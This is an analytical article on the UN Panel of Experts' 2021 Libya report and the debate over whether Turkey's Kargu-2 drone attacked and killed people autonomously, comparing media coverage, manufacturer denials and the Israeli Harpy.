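# What the UN report on Libya showed about the Kargu-2 drone

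## What the UN report says about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone with four rotors, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. An operator can fly it by hand, or software can carry out some or all of the navigation, target selection and attack. It became widely known in 2021 through a report on the civil war in Libya by the UN Panel of Experts, the independent investigators who monitor the country's arms embargo. The Panel named the Kargu-2 as an example of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" that had attacked retreating troops in 2020, in a few sentences on one page of the 548-page report. That passage led news outlets to ask whether a drone acting on its own had killed someone for the first time. STM denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked targets autonomously in Libya, as Shephard Media reported in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

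### The war around Tripoli

On 4 April 2019, armed groups allied with Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya, attacked the capital, Tripoli. The UN-backed Government of National Accord (GNA) held the city, and by the end of the year the two sides had reached a stalemate. According to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), Haftar's forces then controlled the air over most of the country with jets, attack helicopters and large armed drones. The GNA forces had only the Bayraktar TB-2, a Turkish armed drone that a crew flies from the ground. Haftar's forces could easily shoot it down with the Pantsir S-1, a vehicle-mounted air defence system that the United Arab Emirates had given them. Binnie (2019), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reported that since June 2019 Turkey had lost many of the TB-2s it had sent to Libya.

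Turkey then increased its support for the GNA, signing a military cooperation agreement with it on 27 November 2019 and sending frigates, anti-aircraft missiles and guns, electronic jamming equipment and military advisers. By early 2020 Haftar's forces had lost their advantage in the air. GNA forces went on the offensive in March, retook the western coast in April and pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June. The two sides signed a ceasefire in October.

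All of these deliveries were illegal. The Security Council banned the supply of arms to Libya in 2011, and the six-member Panel investigates violations and reports them to the Council. In this report, which covers October 2019 to January 2021, the Panel called the embargo "totally ineffective". It mentioned the Kargu-2 in a short passage on how smuggled weapons had changed the course of the war. The passage summarizes a campaign and does not investigate any particular strike.

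A loitering munition is a single-use weapon, something between a drone and a missile, that flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then crashes into the target and explodes. The journalist James Vincent wrote in The Verge in June 2021 that such weapons wait over an area for a target, usually military hardware. Rešlová reprints his article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

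A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is, roughly, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. States have not agreed on a legal definition. In an August 2021 statement, which Rešlová also reprinted, the ICRC emphasised that the user neither knows nor chooses the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, because the weapon strikes when its surroundings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target.

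A loitering munition is a remote-controlled weapon if an operator watches the video feed and picks the target, but it fits the ICRC's description if the software picks the target. The Kargu-2 could be used either way, and it differs from many other loitering munitions in its intended target. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, explained in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that STM designed it for use against people, with machine-learning software that classifies what appears on camera. The Panel included both terms in its list of abbreviations but defined neither.

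### Paragraph 63: which weapons, and under whose control

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya mentioned the Kargu-2 in paragraph 63 of its report, after describing the howitzers and rocket launchers that GNA forces used to break out of Tripoli. The Panel wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating units, and it gave the Kargu-2 "and other loitering munitions" as examples.

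"Unmanned combat aerial vehicles" are ordinary armed drones such as the TB-2, whose crews choose the targets. The Panel joined them to the LAWS with "or" and did not say which kind of weapon hit which convoy or unit, so this sentence does not show that a Kargu-2 carried out any particular attack. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, obscured this by quoting the sentence with an ellipsis in place of the ordinary drones, which left only the autonomous weapons.

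Despite the "or", the Panel asserted that both kinds of weapon were in action, though it did not separate their effects. In paragraph 64 it wrote that the retreating units suffered "continual harassment from the unmanned combat aerial vehicles and lethal autonomous weapons systems", and it went on to call the two a highly effective combination.

The end of the sentence is also ambiguous, because "other loitering munitions" may be further examples of LAWS or a separate item in the list of attackers. This matters because the Panel also recorded two other loitering munitions in Libya in April 2020, the Israeli Harpy and the Warmate, without naming a state responsible for either. If the Panel counted every loitering munition as a LAWS, readers can learn little from the label about how much the Kargu-2 did by itself.

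Nearly all the later argument comes from the report's next sentence, which is about autonomy. The Panel wrote that the lethal autonomous weapons systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", meaning a working radio link, between the operator and the munition. It called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Soldiers have long used "fire and forget" for missiles that need no guidance after launch because someone has already given them a target. The added "find" implies that the weapon also searches for the target.

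This seems to contradict "remotely engaged" one sentence earlier, because engaging a target remotely normally means that a person does it from a distance, through the kind of link that the LAWS supposedly did not need. The contradiction goes away if "remotely" describes the ordinary drones and only the LAWS lacked the link, or if "remotely" just means "from far away". The second reading seems more likely, because the Panel used the word just as loosely in the next two paragraphs, where it wrote of "remote air attacks" and "remote air technology". On either reading, we can't tell from the word whether a person was in control.

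The word "requiring" also leaves open the possibility that the weapon had a link to its operator. The Panel's sentence would still be true if an operator had watched the video from a Kargu-2 and could have called off its attack.

The Panel wrote that the weapons in Libya were "programmed" to attack without a data link to the operator. This is stronger than saying the Kargu-2 could be programmed that way, which sales material alone could support, and it gives some support to people who take the passage as evidence of autonomous attacks. But the wording describes how someone had set up the weapons, and the passage goes on to call this a "capability". A drone set up to attack without a link may still make a given attack under manual control, or never be launched. The Panel described no attack in which a Kargu-2 found and struck a target with no operator involved.

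Not all of the UN's translators kept this distinction. The Spanish text of the 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya still refers to a "capability", but the French text describes the weapons as actually being in self-guiding mode, and the Russian text refers to full use of autonomous guidance. The Panel wrote in English, so the French and Russian wordings are translators' interpretations and add no evidence. However, people who read the report in those languages saw a firmer claim than the Panel had made.

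### Paragraph 64: what suffered "significant casualties"

Many readers have misread a pronoun in the report and concluded that the Panel reported deaths. After describing the harassment of the retreating units, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that armed drones and LAWS together were defeating the Pantsir S-1 systems. The next sentence begins, "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role", where "These" refers to the Pantsir systems. In The Verge's account, as Rešlová reprinted it, Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the harassment.

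"These" appears to refer to the Pantsirs, which are the last thing mentioned before it. The rest of the sentence makes sense only for equipment, because a soldier can't be used in a "passive electro-optical role". A Pantsir normally finds aircraft by radar, which an enemy can detect and jam. In the passive role, its crew uses cameras instead, which send out no signals. The Panel then said that with the Pantsir threat gone, Haftar's units had no real protection from the air. "Casualties" is an odd word for vehicles, so a reader in a hurry could easily think it meant people.

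The translations of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya report differ here too. In the Russian version, the Pantsir systems took substantial damage, and in the Spanish version, "those missiles" suffered the losses. Only the French version describes Haftar's forces as losing a large number of fighters. The French translation is unreliable in the surrounding paragraphs. It translates the "tactical stalemate" of late 2019 as a tactical change, and it credits the GNA with jets that Russia had supplied to the other side.

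The misreading also appears in otherwise careful accounts. A Utrecht University page correctly notes that the Panel did not specify which weapon did what, but it then asks whether the Kargu-2 or other loitering munitions were "responsible for the casualties". Nasu, writing for the Lieber Institute, stayed closer to the text, noting that the report does not say for certain that unsupervised systems killed human beings.

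In paragraphs 63 and 64, the Panel gave no number of dead or wounded and did not connect any death to a Kargu-2. People very probably died in these attacks, because armed drones that pursue convoys and retreating troops kill people, and destroying a Pantsir may well kill its crew.

### Sources and standard of proof

The Panel did not say how it knew what the weapons were programmed to do. The sentence on autonomy has no footnote, although other statements in the same paragraph do. The Panel cited a news article for the announcement of the offensive and a confidential source for the jamming of Haftar's drones.

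The only remaining sourcing is a general footnote to the heading of the whole passage, where the UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses of Turkey's role in the war, the Panel's own continuing analysis, and commentary on social media. Any of these could be the source for the sentence on autonomy, and outsiders cannot tell which. Testimony from a Turkish or Libyan officer who had seen the drones set up would be good evidence, while a social media post repeating STM's advertising would be nearly worthless.

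The Panel's annexes also include a one-page "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition". The Panel explained that such infographics contain the details and evidence for the major embargo violations. They are therefore meant to document that a weapon reached Libya, not to show how it chose its targets.

In its annex on methods, the Panel committed itself to the "highest achievable standard" of proof. It preferred genuine documents and its own on-site observations. When it could not inspect something, it looked for several independent sources, and it accepted social media as evidence only when such sources supported it. It kept some evidence in secure UN archives to protect the people who had provided it. At least five of the six members had to agree to the text.

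What counts as "achievable" depends on circumstances, however, and the pandemic limited what the Panel could do. Its members reached Libya only in late November 2020, more than five months after Haftar's forces had withdrawn from around Tripoli. The annex uses the stricter phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt", but only in the part on violations of humanitarian law and human rights. For explosive-weapon attacks on civilians, the Panel required at least three kinds of source from a list that included eyewitnesses, images of the damage and an independent investigation by others.

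The passage on the Kargu-2 has no detail comparable to what the Panel gave for two air strikes. The Panel reported that a strike on the Tripoli military academy on 4 January 2020 killed 30 people, and it discussed whether the students were lawful targets. For explosions that killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir that June, it admitted that its images were too coarse to identify the type of weapon.

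The Panel did hedge when it was unsure. In the same paragraph, it wrote that another Turkish drone, the Anka, was "probably" supplying intelligence to the GNA forces, but it did not qualify the sentence on autonomy. Its members apparently believed what they wrote, but without the source, readers have only the Panel's confidence to rely on.

The Panel also got little help from Turkey. Turkish officials answered only 3 of the Panel's 11 letters in its latest mandate period, and the Panel found Turkey in repeated breach of its duty to cooperate. The lists of companies the Panel wrote to include several Turkish firms and the Turkish state's defence procurement agency but not STM, the drone's manufacturer, so they contain no record of the Panel asking STM directly how the drone worked. The Panel said it had offered a chance to reply in the majority of incidents, so leaving out STM did not break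 the Panel's own rules.

### The dates and the finding against Turkey

Press accounts often place the Kargu-2 attack in March 2020. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) dated the drone's likely use to that month. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, which quoted the report's French translation, opened by citing the UN for an autonomous killing on 27 March.

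The 27 March date in paragraph 63 is when the GNA's prime minister announced the offensive. (Elsewhere the UN Panel of Experts on Libya dated the start of the operation to 23 March, so the announcement may have come after it began.) The Panel wrote that Haftar's forces were pursued "subsequently", after the breakout from Tripoli, but gave no date. Those forces were still leaving positions in western Libya in May and early June, so the attacks could have happened at any time in a period of more than two months.

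The Panel's table of illegal transfers to the GNA forces gives a second date for the Kargu-2, 27 May 2020. This is the day the Panel identified the transfer, which could be long after the drones arrived. The same table gives 21 March for a type of Turkish howitzer that, according to the Panel's own evidence, a cargo ship had unloaded in Tripoli on 28 January. So the May date neither rules out nor supports the use of the Kargu-2 in March or April.

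The table also has a remarks column, where the Panel sometimes noted its evidence, such as satellite images or confidential sources. This column is empty for the Kargu-2. For the Anka, the Panel noted more than 80 per cent confidence, based on pictures of wreckage.

The Panel formally found that Turkey had violated the embargo by transferring the Kargu-2 to Libya. The 2011 resolution covers arms and related materiel "of all types", and the Panel applied it in the same way to frigates, howitzers, armoured vehicles and even a diving course for GNA personnel. The embargo applies regardless of how a weapon selects its targets, so to reach this finding the Panel did not need to establish that the Kargu-2 was autonomous.

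## Whether a Kargu-2 attacked on its own and killed anyone

The evidence that a Kargu-2 attacked on its own is weak, and the evidence that it killed someone while doing so is weaker. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya gave its report to the Security Council's sanctions committee on 18 February 2021, and the UN published it in March. The passage on the Kargu-2 attracted almost no attention for more than two months, but by early June it was world news. The Panel had not stated that a drone chose human targets by itself or that it killed anyone, but many readers had concluded both from the passage.

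### How two paragraphs became world news

Two writers found the passage in late May. David Hambling reported it in New Scientist, and Zachary Kallenborn, who studied drone warfare at the University of Maryland, wrote about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, by the defence journalist Steve Trimble, credited the Bulletin article with bringing the passage to public notice.

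Kallenborn titled his piece "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly". The summary under the title, reproduced in RobotShop Community's *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?*, was also cautious, with the drone described as one that "may have been used to attack retreating soldiers". Kallenborn drew on the Panel's description of the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon and on an STM video promoting its "anti-personnel" capabilities. He wrote that the drone could use machine learning to classify objects and so select and attack targets. "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", he wrote, it would probably be the first known killing by an AI-based autonomous weapon. He also asked how anyone could be sure that such weapons "were even used", in a passage that the website BroBible quoted.

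The larger outlets kept some of this caution in their headlines. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun*, The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) and The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* all included "may". But The Independent's headline continued "without being instructed to", which is wrong on any reading of the Panel's words, because someone had to program and launch the drone.

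NPR, the American public broadcaster, made a stronger claim in its headline than in its story. Local stations also carried the story, for example as Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021). The full headline said without qualification that the drone "Was Used In Combat", and the story's web address still contains the words "first battlefield killing", probably from an earlier headline. The text said that the Panel had not explicitly reported any deaths, and that this "may or may not" have been the first such killing.

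All four outlets said that deaths were unconfirmed, but they were less careful about autonomy. NPR wrote that the new development, if confirmed, was a drone with "the capacity to operate autonomously", which it took to mean that no human controls it. A drone with that capacity can still have a human at the controls. Axios cited the UN in describing a drone that uses computer vision to select targets without a link to its operator, but the Panel's sentence on autonomy does not mention computer vision.

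News outlets also turned the Panel's summary of a campaign into a single event. The New York Times wrote of "a battle", NPR of a "skirmish" in March 2020, Axios of "the attack" and The Independent of "the incident". Describing a single attack raises the question of who died in it, and some outlets gave an answer. The New York Post's headline on 29 May was "Killer drone 'hunted down a human target' without being told to". Military Africa (2021) went further and reported that the drone had "killed one of Haftar's soldiers", though the Panel's two paragraphs mention no such soldier.

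Trade journalists also made mistakes. Trimble wrote that a footnote attributed the Kargu-2 attack to a single confidential source, but the Panel had attached that footnote to its statement about the jamming of Haftar's drones.

### Which mode the drone was in

Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, objected that the Panel had not said whether the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously or manually when it attacked. He accepted that the drone was "open to being used in an autonomous way", but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". James Vincent took a similar view in *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?*, a Verge article that quoted McDonald and that Rešlová reprinted in part. Vincent accepted that someone had programmed the drones to work offline, but thought it unclear whether any had attacked while offline. He thought the Panel had not said for certain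 that drones had attacked people autonomously, though it "certainly suggests this could have happened".

Kallenborn told The New York Times that it was not clear whether anyone had allowed the drone to select its own target, or whether it had harmed anyone while doing so, but that the report "heavily implies, but does not state, that it did". He and McDonald agreed on what the Panel had left out, but Kallenborn inferred more from what it had written.

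Kallenborn's inference has some merit. The Panel was explaining how GNA forces had won, and it would be odd to mention the drones' programming there if it had played no part. But the inference is only as reliable as the Panel's information, and the Panel did not say where that came from. Theatrum Belli doubted that anyone could have confirmed that the drones were fully autonomous without equipment to intercept their radio signals. This goes a little too far, since someone who had set up the drones could have told the Panel.

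Both sides mostly treated the question as a choice between two modes, one in which a person picks the target and one in which the software does. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) raised another possibility in *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, which is that the drones may have "simply used algorithms to lock onto and track targets". With a weapon of this kind, an operator picks a target on the video feed and starts the attack, and the software then keeps the target in view and steers the final dive. STM's promotional videos show roughly this sequence. If jamming cut the radio link halfway through the dive, the drone could still hit its target.

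Such a drone would fit the Panel's statement that the weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity", but not the phrase "fire, forget and find", because a person would have found the target. The Panel would then have been right that the drone could attack without a data link, but wrong to call the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon. An observer who heard that the drones kept attacking under jamming could easily have made that mistake, although there is no direct evidence that this happened.

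UNIDIR thought the drones could probably tell people from cars and buildings but could not prioritize objectives or apply the laws of war, and concluded that they were "probably not quite killer robots". This standard is stricter than the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon, which would cover a Kargu-2 that searched an area and dived at the first human shape, even if it could not reason about law or tactics.

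### Whether anyone died

According to NPR, Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, doubted whether the autonomous weapon had caused any casualties. She also told The New York Times that the Panel had not said what specific impact the drone had on the conflict. Axios read the same passage differently, writing that although it was unclear whether soldiers were killed, the UN experts "imply they likely were." *Kargu-2 debate raises awareness of autonomous weapons*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, similarly said that the Panel had implied losses but had not confirmed any.

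Axios did not say which of the report's words implied deaths. If it meant "significant casualties", it misread the report, because the Panel used that phrase about air defence vehicles. "Hunted down and remotely engaged" is better support, since forces that hunt down a retreating enemy usually hit some people. But the Panel wrote this about ordinary armed drones and autonomous weapons together. McDonald noted that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder still to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

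But Franke's doubt is not evidence that the Kargu-2 harmed nobody. The drone carries an explosive charge that scatters shrapnel over a wide area, and STM advertised it for use against people. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that it had been used in Libya multiple times. It would be a little surprising if none of those attacks killed or wounded anyone.

However, the same sources said that human operators had ordered the strikes. It is therefore much more likely that a Kargu-2 killed someone than that a Kargu-2 chose its own victim and killed them. An autonomous killing requires that at least one drone attacked in autonomous mode and that the attack was fatal. If there is a 50% chance that a drone attacked autonomously, and a 50% chance that such an attack killed someone, the chance of an autonomous killing is 25%.

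### What STM advertised and what Turkey denied

STM had advertised much of the autonomy it later denied. According to The Standard's *Robot wars may have started*, the company said Kargu drones could select targets autonomously in a "fire and forget" mode. In other sales material, quoted by The Verge, STM wrote that onboard machine-learning algorithms let the drone act against "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)". Project Ploughshares noted that Murat İkinci, a former general manager of STM, said each Kargu-2 had facial recognition.

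Al-Monitor also wrote that the drone's autonomous mode allows it to attack without a data link. But its wording is almost identical to the Panel's, so Al-Monitor may have been repeating the UN report rather than confirming it independently.

STM has a reason to exaggerate what its drones can do, because it wants to sell them, and its claims about swarms show how easily such exaggeration spreads. The Independent and Al-Monitor both reported that the Kargu could already operate in swarms of up to 20 drones, though Kallenborn had written that this was still in development. UNIDIR warned that a defence contractor's grand claims about artificial intelligence are often about as credible as a bad actor's denials. Advertising can support the view that the Kargu-2 had an autonomous attack mode, but it can't show that anyone switched the mode on in Libya.

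After the news coverage, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone could attack by itself. The EurAsian Times cited the newspaper Nikkei Asia as the source of the denial. Güleryüz said that the drone's autonomy "is mostly used for navigation purposes", and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. He said the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button", and that the operator could cancel at any time before the strike.

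Read literally, the remark about the button could describe an operator who pushes it once and then lets the drone choose its target. Project Ploughshares gave a fuller version that rules out that possibility, in which the operator must verify the particular target and then launch the attack. If that is accurate, the Kargu-2 could not have attacked autonomously in Libya or anywhere else, at least with the software STM supplied.

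This is the most sweeping of the denials and the hardest to believe, because it contradicts what STM had told customers. Either the advertising or the denial was misleading, and STM stood to gain from both. Güleryüz also had good reason to play down the drone's autonomy, since campaigners were calling for a treaty against such weapons and foreign governments could cut off parts. The Standard reported that Canada had blocked exports of drone components to Turkey in April 2021, partly over evidence that Canadian parts had ended up in the Nagorno-Karabakh war.

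İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, made a narrower denial. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field". But he said that Turkey never attacked a target it could not identify with complete certainty, and that its armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. If "this capability" meant the Kargu-2, he contradicted Güleryüz, who had called an attack without an operator impossible, but Demir may have meant Turkish industry in general.

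Demir's denial is about the rules of the Turkish Armed Forces. Those rules would not cover a Libyan crew, and the Panel had attributed the offensive to GNA forces without saying who operated the Kargu-2. The existence of a rule also does not prove that every soldier followed it. Demir was also defending an industry that his agency promotes and a government that the Panel had just found in breach of the arms embargo.

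A Turkish delegate repeated the denial between 28 June and 2 July 2021, during informal talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty through which states discuss autonomous weapons. The delegate said the Panel was wrong and the munition was remotely controlled. Project Ploughshares cautioned that statements in informal talks do not necessarily represent a government's official position.

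The military sources who spoke to Al-Monitor are more useful, because they described what happened in Libya. They said that the drones flew autonomously only to reach the target area, that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike, and that nobody had allowed the drones to select and hit targets with artificial intelligence. The sources were anonymous and had the same national interest as Demir, but they also confirmed that Kargu-2s had been in action in Libya. That admission went against Turkey's interest, because the Panel had called the drones' delivery illegal, so it deserves more trust than the denial that they attacked on their own. An operator could still have broken the rules, or there could have been an attack that the sources did not know about.

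The Turkish accounts also disagree about navigation. Demir said a human controlled the flight to the target as well, but Al-Monitor's sources said the drones flew there by themselves. Güleryüz called navigation the main use of the drone's autonomy. Demir may have been speaking loosely, but the disagreement makes his assurance about the final order less convincing.

All of them said that a person made the decision to attack, but they would also say this if it were false and the truth was embarrassing. Their denials make an autonomous attack seem somewhat less likely, mainly because Al-Monitor's account includes operational detail, but they don't prove that no such attack happened.

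### Whether "quite possibly" survives

Given these objections, the claim that the first autonomous killing happened in Libya is not justified. Nobody has identified a victim, a date or a particular strike, or shown that a Kargu-2 was in autonomous mode when it hit anyone. Kallenborn's more cautious "quite possibly" is easier to defend.

His question was whether someone had "used" a flying killer robot in Libya, which can mean two things. If a killer robot is any drone able to choose and attack people by itself, then sending a Kargu-2 into battle counts as using one, even with an operator flying it. Turkish sources confirmed that the drone was in Libya, so in that sense the answer is probably yes, provided STM's advertising was roughly true. If the question is whether a Kargu-2 chose its own target, "quite possibly" is about the strongest answer the evidence supports, and perhaps slightly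 too strong. McDonald's objection doesn't undermine that answer, because he accepted that autonomous use was possible. Güleryüz's denial would, but only for readers who trust him, as STM's chief executive, over the company's own brochures.

The right wording also depends on the Panel's source for its sentence on autonomy, which it did not name. "Quite possibly" is reasonable or even cautious if the Panel had first-hand testimony, but a plain "possibly" would be fairer if it had only STM's marketing.

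Kallenborn himself moved towards the weaker claim. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he said it was unknown whether anyone had used the drone autonomously against people, but that "we know the weapon can". He argued that the only real question was whether one operator had decided to use its autonomous mode against humans. He conceded that Libya was not a "particularly spectacular or even clear example", but valued the media attention because it might lead to serious discussion of the risks. The university was less careful than its own expert and opened the page with a drone that "autonomously attacked soldiers".

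Other writers also thought the case important without claiming that a drone had killed on its own. UNIDIR argued that it showed how hard it would be to verify any rule on autonomy, and that the first users of such weapons would be groups willing to accept unreliable ones. Nasu, writing for the Lieber Institute, called the debate about a first death "misguided" because it overlooked whether the attacks were lawful. The Panel had described attacks on retreating troops, some of whom might have been wounded or trying to surrender. Nasu doubted that image-recognition software could reliably identify such people, whom the law protects, and said commanders were responsible for sparing them whether or not a person supervised the drone.

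These are good reasons to care about the Kargu-2, but they are not evidence about what it did in 2020. Kallenborn (2025) still made this distinction in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, an article on how to verify the use of autonomous weapons. Kallenborn wrote that the UN report "alleges" the attack and noted both Demir's denial and his admission that Turkey could field the technology.

### Later repetition of the claim

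Some later writers dropped the qualifications. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the Panel as its source for saying that autonomous drones tracked and attacked retreating forces "in Libya in 2021", and calls this "one of the first documented cases" of such weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control. The attacks took place in 2020, and the UN report came out in 2021. The word "documented" is a more serious error, because the Panel did not document any drone making a targeting decision.

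The Signal's 2025 magazine article *Terminators* adds details of its own. It says that in Tripoli on 27 March 2020, Libyan forces sent out Kargu-2s to hunt "people suspected of working with" Haftar's militia, and it calls this the first known case of killer robots sent to kill human beings. That is the date of the GNA prime minister's announcement. The Panel wrote of supply convoys and retreating military units, not of suspects.

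*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) avoids this mistake. It says that the Kargu-2 was deployed in Libya and calls it one of the leading weapons able to detect targets and launch itself at them. But it adds that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used these weapons' autonomous modes in operations without human oversight.

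## Whether the Harpy had already done the same

Even if a Kargu-2 did choose its own target in Libya, it may not have been the first weapon to do so. Sceptics usually cite the Harpy, a much older loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) that finds and attacks radars with no operator involved after launch. The Harpy is a good comparison for autonomy, but a weaker one for what made the Libyan story alarming, which was the idea of a machine picking out people.

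### How a Harpy attacks

Anti-radiation missiles home in on the signal a radar sends out, so soldiers often turn their radars off, as James Vincent noted in the Verge article that Rešlová reprinted. The Harpy overcomes this defense by staying in the air until the soldiers turn the radars back on.

According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had successfully combined anti-radiation missiles with decoy drones. SIPRI dated the first generation of loitering munitions to the late 1980s and early 1990s.

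A crew launches the Harpy from a canister on land or on a ship. The crew has to choose an area but doesn't need to choose a target, and IAI advertises that the Harpy can be launched "without prior intelligence on the target's location". The Harpy flies to the area using GPS coordinates or a programmed route, then turns on its seeker, a sensor that picks up radar signals. The seeker locates a signal and identifies its frequency, according to Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a sales page. The software compares the signal with the kinds of radar programmed into it. It may follow rules about which kind to attack first, and move on to a secondary target if the preferred one doesn't appear. The Harpy then dives at the source of the signal and explodes.

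SIPRI gave a nine-hour flight time for a newer version, the Harpy NG, and Palladyne AI advertises the same for the Harpy. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find nothing to attack.

In 2017, SIPRI identified only four loitering munitions in service that could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves, all of them Israeli. The Harpy was the only one of the four without a mode in which a human supervised the attack and could call it off. This makes it a clearer example than the Kargu-2, because showing that a Harpy hit something is enough to show that it attacked autonomously.

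### Its record in combat, and in Libya

It is harder to show that a Harpy has hit something in a war. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises more than 40 years of operational experience and "unmatched mission success in combat", but names no war, customer or strike. Forty years would also put the Harpy in service by 1985, slightly earlier than SIPRI's dates suggest.

SIPRI's example of combat use is a different weapon, the Harop, an upgraded Harpy. In April 2016 Azerbaijan's forces used it in Nagorno-Karabakh to hit six Armenian targets, including artillery, air defences and a bus full of volunteers, reportedly in the mode with a human supervisor. The Harpy's autonomy is well established, but the evidence that it has been used in combat is largely a claim by the company that sells it.

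The UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed the Harpy among the illegal transfers to GNA forces and dated its identification to 6 April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2's. The panel named no state as responsible for the Harpy, and said in a note to the table that it was not accusing a weapon's country of manufacture unless it listed that country as responsible. The entry is therefore not evidence that Israel sent Harpys to Libya.

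The Panel's table listed both weapons as loitering munitions, but its passage on lethal autonomous weapons named only the Kargu-2. This is odd, because "fire, forget and find" describes the Harpy almost perfectly. The Panel may have counted the Harpy among the "other loitering munitions" in that passage. The Harpy seeks out radars, so it would have been useful against the Pantsir air defence systems of Haftar's forces.

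But the Panel did not mention a Harpy attack there, and a Harpy could not have found a Pantsir whose crew had turned off the radar and was relying on cameras. It also could not have found an ordinary supply truck, which sends out no radar signal, so if an autonomous weapon did pursue convoys and retreating soldiers, it was not a Harpy.

### The argument that Libya was no first

If a LAWS is any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action, the Harpy has been one for decades, and a Kargu-2 that attacked by itself in 2020 was a later example. Jack McDonald objected that nobody knew which mode the Kargu-2 was in. The objection based on the Harpy would apply even if everyone knew the Kargu-2 was in autonomous mode.

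Ulrike Franke made a similar argument on Twitter, which Middle East Eye reported in *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. She said that loitering munitions had been in combat for "a while" and that those in Libya did not seem more advanced than those in other conflicts. She thought that "what's new here isn't the event" but the UN's decision to call them lethal autonomous weapon systems. Middle East Eye asked the Panel's coordinator how the weapons in Libya differed from other loitering munitions, but had received no answer by publication.

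Franke was probably right about the label. If the Panel had used "loitering munition" throughout, as it did in its table, the passage would have attracted much less attention.

Loitering munitions had long been used in combat, but SIPRI found that people controlled the large majority of them remotely, so this history doesn't show that autonomous attacks were routine. The Harop, whose strikes are documented, reportedly had a human supervisor. The Harpy certainly had none, and IAI says it has been used in combat but does not describe that use. The objection is therefore right that armed forces had owned autonomous weapons for decades, but the evidence that they had already attacked with one is weaker and, like much of the evidence about the Kargu-2, comes from advertising.

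Vincent also pointed out that a definition broad enough to cover the Harpy would make a landmine a killer robot, since a mine attacks without human oversight. Most people would not accept that, but the same reasoning that dismisses the Libyan case because of the Harpy would also dismiss the Harpy because of the landmine.

### What an autonomous Kargu-2 would add

The most important difference is that STM designed the Kargu-2 to attack people. Nasu, writing for the Lieber Institute, contrasted it with the Harpy on this point. The Harpy targets radars, though it can also kill people near them, such as their crews.

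This matters legally because an air defence radar is by nature a military object until someone dismantles it, while a person's status can change in seconds, as when a soldier surrenders or a civilian takes up arms. For this reason, Bode and Watts (2023) argued in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it may be reasonable to program a weapon to recognise armoured vehicles but not people.

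The ICRC made the same distinction. In the August 2021 statement that Rešlová reprinted, it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest, for example by limiting how long and over how large an area they operate. An autonomous Kargu-2 attack on soldiers would violate the proposed ban. The Harpy would be subject to the restrictions, and might well violate the one requiring that a human be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

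Landmines complicate this reply because they have long killed people whom nobody selected. But a mine stays where someone put it and explodes under whoever steps on it, whereas a drone that searches an area for people and attacks those who look like soldiers would be new.

The two weapons also differ in how they recognise a target. The Harpy detects radar signals, which few things besides a radar produce. Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street does not carry a high-powered radar, but that image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. He added that, in one study, changing a single pixel made such software reach a completely different conclusion.

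Image recognition has improved since Kallenborn said this in 2021, but the relevant software is what a small drone could carry in 2020. Bode and Watts reported that most target-recognition software could reliably detect only large, clearly defined objects such as tanks and radar installations. Of the 24 loitering munitions they studied, they thought only the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3 might use artificial intelligence in targeting. Kallenborn's original claim could be true even if a Harpy had killed someone earlier, because he wrote of the first known killing by an "AI-based" autonomous weapon, and the Harpy's radar seeker does not fit that description.

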